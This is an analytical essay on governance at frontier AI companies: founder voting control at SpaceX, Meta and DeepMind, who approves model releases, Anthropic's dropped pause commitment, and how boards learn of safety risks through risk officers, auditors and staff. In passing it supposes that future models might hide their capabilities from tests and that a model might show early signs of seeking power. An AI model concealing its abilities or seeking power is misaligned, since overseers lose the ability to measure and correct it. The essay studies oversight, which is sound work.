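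Extra votes seem to reduce the value a founder adds to a company. In *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?*, Villalonga and Amit (2006) studied Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000. They found that family companies were worth more than others when the founder was chief executive, or was chairman alongside a hired chief executive, but that devices such as super-voting shares reduced this premium. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018) found that companies with two classes of shares were worth more at listing than similar companies with one, but that this advantage disappeared within about a decade. That fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's view that founder control is useful at first and deteriorates over time.

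All of these studies measured value to investors, so harm to outsiders would count against a company only if the company had to pay for it.

### Whose caution prevails

Voting control determines whose attitude to risk the company follows, but it does not make the founder more or less careful. In the earlier example, the ideal was to release only models with less than a 5% risk of serious failure. Suppose the shareholders would elect directors willing to release models with up to a 15% risk, while the founder would accept only up to 8%. If the decision-maker knows each model's risk, founder control turns an average loss of 0.375 per model into a gain of 0.08. If the two limits were swapped, founder control would turn that gain into that loss.

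A founder with enough votes can delay a profitable model for six months out of caution despite a falling share price, but can also carelessly cut testing short over shareholders' objections. Anthropic has warned that its structure, which gives its co-founders extra votes, may produce decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

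Goshen and Hamdani's argument applies only partly to safety. Outsiders cannot easily check a founder's belief that a model is safe, just as they cannot easily check a belief that a product will sell. But the people a model might harm, unlike investors, have not agreed to bear the risk of a founder's mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy would not reliably protect these people, because outside shareholders might vote to replace a cautious founder with a faster one. The remedy's ten-year wait is also long for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

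### SpaceX: a founder the board cannot dismiss

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to the June 2026 prospectus, he would hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. Most of those votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. Class B holders alone elect five of the eight directors, and Musk has about 91.6% of that class. He also has enough votes overall to elect the other three.

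Most founder-controlled boards have the formal authority to dismiss the founder but lack the real authority. SpaceX's board lacks even the formal authority, because under the company's charter only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers pointed out that he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

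The share counts in the prospectus imply that Musk owns a little under half of the company. Class B shares generally turn into Class A when their owner sells them, and other people hold only about 500 million Class B shares. On those figures, Musk could cut his stake to roughly 4% of the company and still choose five of the eight directors, which is the situation Bebchuk and Kastiel feared.

All the other directors joined after Musk became chairman in 2002. The board classifies five of the eight as independent. Ira Ehrenpreis, one of the five, also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and Steve Jurvetson used to be a Tesla director. Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. Antonio Gracias, whom the board does not classify as independent, runs an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI's subsidiaries for about $20 billion over the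 life of the contracts. He was also due to join the committee that recommends directors and oversees executives' pay.

The prospectus gives no director or committee the specific job of reviewing the safety of Grok, xAI's model. The audit committee helps the board oversee legal compliance, which presumably includes the new state laws on AI safety. xAI's frontier safety framework, in force since June 30, covers the risks of developing and releasing models such as Grok (xAI, 2026).

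Liberal.gr's *xAI*, a Greek summary of reporting by The Verge and TechCrunch, quoted a former employee who called safety a dead area at xAI. Another former employee said Musk was trying to make the model less restrained because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The article also noted that people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, including fake pictures of real women and of minors.

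In June 2026 an engineer who had left xAI the previous September sued, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). The engineer, Devin Kim, said he had warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (凤凰网科技, *SpaceX上市前被起诉*, 2026, in Chinese).

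These are allegations and anonymous recollections, mostly from people who had left, and they concern the period before SpaceX was a listed company. SpaceX has since launched Grok 4.7 with what *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes as safety upgrades. If the former employee was right about Musk's motives, Musk would be acting on an unusual view of what safety means, not out of greed or laziness. The charter protects that view from the board as fully as it protects his plans for rockets.

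### Meta: shareholders who could ask but not win

Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of Meta's votes, according to the company's recent filings, though he owns only about 13% of its shares. For years, shareholder activists brought proposals on children's safety to Meta's annual meetings. The company opposed them, and none passed. With 60% of the votes against it, a proposal that won half of the remaining votes would finish with 20% of the total.

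State governments had more success. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Up to $17.1 billion was for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion was for Texas, according to *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026). California accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The main agreement still needed a court's approval.

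A Reuters report in The Straits Times presented Meta as a case of a visionary chief executive ignoring investors at his peril. The settlement was modest for Meta, which will pay $18 billion over ten years and made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024 alone. Four of the states had been likely to seek close to $200 billion in penalties, according to Reuters' *Meta agrees to pay $18 billion to settle US lawsuits* (2026). Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta, so his share of the settlement is a little over $2 billion. The other shareholders, including those who had raised the issue, bear the rest.

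Meta's settlement with the state attorneys general suggests that when a founder can outvote everyone else, effective pressure has to come from people who do not need votes. The attorneys general obtained limits that a court can enforce. The settlement does not prove that the proposals would have protected children, because it ended the case without a judgment on the states' claims, and a company can publish a report on a problem without fixing it. The case also concerns social media rather than the safety of AI models, although Zuckerberg has the same control over both.

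SpaceX's shareholders would find it hard even to bring a proposal to a vote. A shareholder who wants to propose something must have held at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for six months. They must also solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. They can't do this without asking Musk, because all the other shareholders together hold less than 18%.

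### Google DeepMind: a founder without votes

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders gave up ownership of DeepMind in January 2014, when Google bought it for $600 million. According to the article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. The founders also agreed to the sale on the understanding that Google would keep their technology out of military use.

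In late 2015 DeepMind's founders began asking Alphabet for more. They proposed a governing board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, so neither side could win a vote without persuading at least two of the independents. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also designed a new legal form, a "global interest company", to go with the board. They planned to raise $5 billion and leave if the talks failed, and the investor Reid Hoffman committed $1 billion.

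In mid-2017 Suleyman told the whole staff at a gathering in the Scottish Highlands that DeepMind would become a separate company. A few weeks later Google sent the proposal back with many changes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders who held most of Alphabet's votes, had largely withdrawn from the business by then, and Sundar Pichai, a hired chief executive, was making the decisions.

The founders never used their plan to leave. In 2021 Hassabis told staff that the effort to win more autonomy was over, according to the technology site Fudzilla. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member.

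Hermalin and Weisbach's model explains why Google, which had no obvious replacement for Hassabis and his researchers, negotiated for so long. But the founders wanted a permanent limit on Google's power as owner, and Google could keep refusing for as long as they stayed. It is unclear whether the proposed board would have made DeepMind safer. It would have shielded the founders from Google's commercial demands, but also made it harder for Google to overrule them if they were the ones taking risks.

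Hassabis lost more of his authority in 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he stepped down as chief executive in August to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, reporting to Pichai. Hassabis said he chose to hand over daily operations so he could concentrate on the larger questions about AI. Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Pichai told staff that the company had to move faster.

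An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Google's headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. At about the same time, Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its lobbying and public policy department, according to *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an article on a little-known website. Some employees feared that the team would lose its independence and its access to the people building the models. Hassabis had no votes he could have used to stop the move.

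## Who decides whether a model is released

At the leading AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model, and a founder is usually one of them. Under each company's frontier safety framework, staff test the model, reviewers consider the results, and senior managers approve or refuse the launch. Some boards can reverse that decision, while others have no stated role in it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

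OpenAI's staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. They report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees that judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, this group can only make recommendations. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and reverse the decision.

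Letting directors reverse a launch decision gives them less control than requiring their approval, because the launch goes ahead if they do nothing. Suppose the directors understand only one proposal in ten, as in the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model. If every launch needs their approval, they can delay the other nine until they have seen enough evidence, but if they can only reverse decisions, those nine go ahead unless they are willing to stop launches they do not understand.

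Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to internal councils. When a model reaches a danger level the company has defined, a body such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council must accept a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before general release. Meta's 2025 framework gave the decision to senior managers without naming them. xAI's 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced, proposed a "risk owner" for each major danger, an employee responsible for reducing it, but left open who has the final say over a release.

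### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Under the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans it covers can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and the company's trust.

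The directors therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They may learn about a particular model even later, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each launch. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a risk analysis, but the policy does not require anyone to consult the board first. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

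The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves training and release decisions, reviews major contracts and checks that safety work has enough resources. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took the role in 2024, according to the technology website AI Productivity. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the policy's February 2026 version, still lists the chief science officer among those with a veto. In a November post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of the company's safety work.

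A second signature is useful if the second person is more cautious than the first. The executive in the earlier example would accept a 15% risk of serious failure. If a colleague who accepts no more than 8% must also agree, the company releases only models whose risk is below 8%, and the board's average loss of 0.375 per model becomes a gain of 0.08. If both would accept 15%, the second signature changes nothing. Dario Amodei and Kaplan founded Anthropic together and share in its commercial success, so their limits may well be close. Because of his two posts, Kaplan also approves models that come out of the research he helps lead.

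Anthropic requires board approval for one kind of decision. A company may argue that releasing its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same risk. If this argument plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, which presumably includes judging whether the role was major. The rule also gives executives who would rather not ask the board a reason to justify a release on other grounds.

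Employees can report breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a director. An employee who thinks the executives followed every step but still reached a reckless conclusion has no breach to report. The best option then is to contribute to the internal criticism of the draft, which reaches the board after the decision.

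| Company and version | Who assesses the model | Who decides on release | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety staff test; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | The chief executive or someone he designates | A committee can demand reports and reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In-house experts, with criticism from colleagues | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards; must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
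| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Research and safety staff | Internal councils | Little or none specified |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams | Senior managers | Little or none specified |
| xAI, 2025 | Staff, with a risk owner for each major danger | Not specified | Little or none specified |

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve companies' frameworks with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

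The study scored board oversight by whether the board has a committee that oversees decisions about risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic had put its main check inside management, and it scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75% for governance as a whole, compared with a median of 20%. That gap was wider than in any of the three other areas they marked. They suggested that companies can copy governance from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, weak board oversight is one of the easier faults to fix.

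The marks measure what companies have written down, and a committee that looks good on paper can still be told too little. OpenAI scored 90%, but the break-in at Hugging Face still happened seven months later. A company might also consult its directors more often than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

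Anthropic has since given its board and trust more to do. In February 2026 it began requiring them to approve arguments based on rivals' risks. In April it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. These changes would probably raise the 25%, but the February revision also removed the firmest limit on what the executives could do.

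### The pause Anthropic gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic said it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. If a model was about to reach a level before those safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same danger levels without equivalent protection.

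Version 3.0, issued on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay more advanced models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, but only in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it must delay until its own are at least as good. Otherwise the executives weigh the risks against the benefits and publish their reasoning.

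Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards meant for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

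Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that if Anthropic had declared a model over one of the higher danger lines, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of the pressure but not of anyone giving in to it.

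The pressure arises because a small difference in judgement can have large consequences. Suppose staff score a model's danger out of 100, and a score of 50 or more triggers a pause that costs a year's revenue. Whoever decides whether an ambiguous result deserves a 49 or a 51 also decides whether the company loses that revenue. If the score only goes into a report, the same two points might change a sentence. In Adams and Ferreira's model, an executive tells the board about a problem only if the chance of being overruled is low enough, and an automatic pause raises that chance to 100%.

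Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the old policy's danger levels. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The rewrite then removed that level and kept only a higher one.

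Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and having a public goal made it easier to get. He thinks the goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable, while later goals were so far out of reach that staff had no realistic way to plan for them. He believes most of the policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and that the leadership backed it.

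### Promises and measurements

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Readers argued this in comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A third commenter pointed to his financial interest in Anthropic's stock-market listing through his wife, Daniela Amodei. She is Anthropic's president and chairs the board that approves changes to the policy.

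Mowshowitz relayed a different objection that bears on Karnofsky's argument. If Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure a model's abilities when a pause depends on the result, that is a reason to doubt whether it can govern itself at all. The company could have kept the pause and had outsiders do the measuring. Removing the pause makes honest reporting easier, but it also means that a report of danger no longer triggers one.

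Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would not keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also noted that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Among other changes, they suggested requiring the board's approval before the release of any model above a certain level of capability, which they thought would burden Anthropic little.

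November 2026 offered a first test of whether a company reports danger more readily when reporting it doesn't trigger an automatic pause. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

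Anthropic soon agreed. On November 2 it had told investors that it might be approaching the threshold, and by November 10 it was telling them to treat it as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article relaying Gizmodo's reporting. Under the old policy, this admission could have forced a pause. This fits Karnofsky's view, but Anthropic also had other reasons to be frank. Outsiders had just said much the same in public, and a company about to sell shares takes a legal risk if it misleads investors.

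Because of this admission, the new policy now requires Anthropic to commission an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and omits important information from its public version. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their comments before going ahead.

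On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, Anthropic had added a line to its policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The pause shows that a founder-executive can choose caution at a commercial cost when no rule requires it. But by default the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can also decide when the pause ends.

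### Who can change the rules

A safety limit constrains executives only if they cannot rewrite it themselves. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides on them, as with releases. The board can step in, but changes do not need its approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

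Anthropic's executives could not drop the promise to pause on their own authority. If the company followed its procedure, the directors agreed to the February revision that dropped it. The revision is therefore a poor example of executives bypassing their board, though the executives may still have held the real authority. Karnofsky and his colleagues had worked on the problem for a year, and the directors had to judge a complete rewrite largely on evidence from the people who wanted it.

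Executives can also change a rule's effect without amending it if its wording is loose enough. Anthropic's policy depends on terms such as "strong argument" and "significantly more capable", and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how they apply. More precise rules can be hard to apply or go out of date quickly. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, because each version proved hard to apply. In 2024 it decided not to have the board approve safety tests in advance, reasoning that the best tests changed too often.

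The running example shows why it is not enough for the board to control the wording of the limit. Suppose the board sets a limit of 5% and the executive would prefer 15%. If the executive can amend the limit, the board loses 0.375 per model on average, the same as with no limit. If only the board can amend it and someone independent measures the risk, the board gains 0.125. But if an executive like the earlier honest optimist, who sees only a third of the true risk, does the measuring, the board loses 0.375 again.

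A board that cannot measure risk itself can still set limits that are easy to check. It could forbid any release before outside testers have reported, or require a vote of the directors before any training run above a certain size. Directors can check whether a report has arrived, or how much computing power a run will use, without settling how dangerous the model is. Such limits are cruder than a judgement about risk and will sometimes delay a harmless model, but they leave executives much less room to decide that the rule does not apply.

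## How safety information reaches the board

Requiring outside testers to report before a release does little good if the directors never see the report, or see only a summary that leaves out the worst result. Directors usually learn about a model from someone who works for the chief executive, and what they know depends on what that person tells them.

### Reports through the chief executive

Most of what a board learns comes from papers that the chief executive's staff prepare for its meetings. At an AI company, these might cover test results, planned launches and recent incidents. The people who ran the tests write up their findings, their manager shortens the write-up, a senior executive picks out what seems important, and the chief executive settles the agenda.

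Information gets lost on its way to the board even when everyone is honest. Suppose a worrying test result has to go through four people, each of whom passes it on 80% of the time. The board will hear about 41% of such results. If an auditor independently finds half of them and reports directly to the board, that share rises to 70%. An auditor who relies on the chief executive's papers won't raise that share, because he learns only what the board already knows.

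Executives may also tell the board only what they think it wants to hear, as Schuett warned in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). A board that has heard of no problems cannot easily tell whether there are any, so it needs at least one source of safety information that the chief executive does not control.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies organise these sources with a scheme called the three lines of defence:

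1. The staff who make and sell the product also manage its risks.
2. Specialists in risk, law and compliance advise those staff and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

The product staff and the specialists answer to management, while the auditors are meant to be independent of it. Regulators began recommending the scheme after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors worldwide, 75% of those who knew of the scheme said their organisation followed it.

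*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might divide responsibility for managing risk. Research leads would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, a chief risk officer and the lawyers would challenge them, and auditors would test whether the arrangement worked. Schuett advised against giving the challenging role to existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see managing risk as their job. At the time, he found no sign that research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind used this arrangement. The big technology companies had internal auditors, but the auditors often neglected the risks of AI to society.

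Since then, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have taken on some of the specialists' work. Both are part of management, so neither can substitute for an internal auditor.

Critics of the scheme, whose arguments Schuett reviewed, say that product staff often gain more from profits than from caution. They add that risk specialists can grow too close to product staff or lack the skill to argue with them, and may not notice that they see only what product staff choose to show them. Each team may also assume that another is dealing with a problem. Schuett found no good study of whether the scheme as a whole reduces harm. There is weak evidence on both sides, since the scheme is popular but companies that used it have still had scandals. There is better evidence on two of its parts, risk officers and internal audit.

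### A risk officer who answers to the board

A chief risk officer gathers information from across the company and reports how much risk the company is taking and whether its safeguards are working. If the officer reports only to the chief executive, the board gets the chief executive's version. Reporting directly to the board avoids this, but the officer may still hesitate to do so if the chief executive sets their pay or can dismiss them. The officer also depends on what the product staff disclose.

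Banks offer some evidence on whether the reporting line matters. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with their results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than the others, which in a crisis mostly meant smaller losses. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

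Most of the other features of risk governance that Aebi and colleagues examined made no clear difference. Banks with more independent boards did about the same or worse. The researchers suggested that boards had pushed banks to take risks to make more money for shareholders, and that those risks only later turned out badly. If so, some boards may have wanted those risks, and better information would not have changed their minds. The researchers also pointed out that a strict risk officer holds down profits in good years, so investors may see the post as a cost until something goes wrong.

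Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including whether the chief risk officer was one of the bank's top executives. In a version covering 74 companies, those with high scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during the financial crisis. In the 2013 version, published under the same title and covering 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk afterwards, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

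These studies cannot easily show that strong risk officers made banks safer, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint them. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, addressed this problem by studying banks that were legally required to have risk oversight functions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The officer had to report to both the chief executive and the committee.

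The study covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. It also compared banks just above each size limit with banks just below it. Neither the committees nor the risk officers reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that the officers increased it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offered two possible explanations for a lack of effect. Banks might appoint officers without giving them real power, or the people appointed might not be good enough to catch serious problems. They also cited earlier research in which hiring a chief risk officer led banks to use more derivatives, perhaps because the appointment made executives feel entitled to take more risk.

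The results are compatible if a risk officer's power matters more than the title. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see whether a bank had a risk officer but not whether the officer had influence with the board. An AI company that appoints a head of safety should therefore not expect much from the appointment alone. The directors would also have to meet the officer without the chief executive present and be able to block the officer's dismissal or cuts to the officer's budget.

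However, the comparison with AI is loose. Like the studies of founders, these studies measured results for companies and their investors, not harm to outsiders. Bank risk officers can also draw on long records of bad loans and market falls. Without such records, a safety officer who reports directly to the board might give it estimates that are independent but still badly wrong.

### Internal audit

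An internal auditor's main job is to tell the directors how far they can trust everyone else's reports. In Schuett's example, a risk officer reports on the level of risk, and the chief auditor tells the board that the officer's method is flawed. The auditor works inside the company but answers to the board, usually through its audit committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

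Schuett gave several reasons for auditors to examine an AI company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Staff may not test for some capabilities, and results from a laboratory may not show how a model will behave in use. The people who build a model often test it too, and may play down a bad result without meaning to. Some future models might also hide what they can do. Auditors could question how staff choose the tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how informative the tests are.

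Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. If staff conclude that the safeguards are good enough to avoid a pause, auditors can interview those involved and read the documents to see whether staff reached that conclusion honestly or only completed the required steps as a formality.

This kind of checking could even catch the honest optimist in the earlier example. An auditor who compared the optimist's past predictions with later test results might notice that the predictions were always too low.

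Managers can filter what auditors see by withholding documents or making it awkward to ask for them, and they can also win the auditors over. Schuett noted research in which internal auditors teamed up with the managers they were supposed to watch, and complaints in other industries that auditors step in too late. Auditing also slows work down, and AI companies may struggle to find people who understand both audit and AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares an in-house team, an outside firm, and an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The mixed arrangement looks best suited to AI, because the head of audit would see the company every day and could call on technical specialists as needed.

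The evidence that internal audit works is encouraging but limited. In one study Schuett cited, heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany took part in a survey comparing audited and unaudited parts of the same company. Managers of the audited parts thought their risks had fallen by more, but the risks may not actually have fallen.

More checks do not always make a board better informed. Schuett warned that directors who receive uncoordinated reports from auditors, risk staff and outside experts can tire of them, and that each group may assume another has covered a particular danger. He thought the internal auditors should coordinate the other groups.

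### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator, which has no stake in a model's launch, can test the model and tell the board how it behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and a company that hires one can usually decide what it tests, how long it has and who receives the results.

Schuett thought outside audits should supplement internal ones, not replace them. Outside auditors may lack context, and companies may not want to show them sensitive research. These auditors also tend to see a company at one moment, while its models and safeguards keep changing, so an evaluator who tests a model in March may know nothing about the version customers use in June.

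The evaluator in the earlier example helped the board only because the verdict reached it unchanged. If the executive receives the report first and can leave it out of the board papers, the board may never see an unfavourable verdict. Directors can avoid this by hiring the evaluator themselves and asking for the full report.

### Staff who raise concerns

Employees know things that routine reports don't cover, such as that a team rushed a test or that a manager ignored its result. They usually first tell their manager, who may be responsible for the problem. Schuett imagined a case in which an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Loyalty to colleagues can also keep people quiet. The law protects some whistleblowers, but employees still need someone to tell. Schuett proposed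 the internal auditors because they do not work for management.

A company can also lose these warnings by disbanding the team that would have raised them. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified in 2026 that the company told her at the end of 2024 it would dissolve the team. OpenAI offered the members a chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none in which she could continue that work, so she left.

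Staff complaints are hard for directors to judge. An employee may have seen only part of what happened, be repeating a colleague's story or have a grudge against a manager. Directors who act without checking may treat an executive unfairly, but asking the executive may expose the person who complained. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023.

### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

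Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury heard testimony from former directors and executives about what OpenAI's board had known. Some of it concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release. This body was separate from the board of directors.

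Press reports sometimes treat three separate episodes as one. The first is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director, said the "entire board" had expressed "extreme concern" that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". The jury had reason to treat Zilis's evidence with care, because she has worked for Musk and has four children with him, but Toner's account agrees with hers on this point.

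Toner testified that, in a separate episode, Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, a later and more capable model, without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and that she learned of this afterwards. Campbell's evidence was that the release took place in India, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Local News Matters (2026) wrote that the directors had no advance notice of "ChatGPT-4", which seems to combine this episode with the launch of ChatGPT.

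The most serious allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. Toner testified that the Deployment Safety Board did not review it and that Altman told the directors no review was needed. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Altman’s words*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at OpenAI, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

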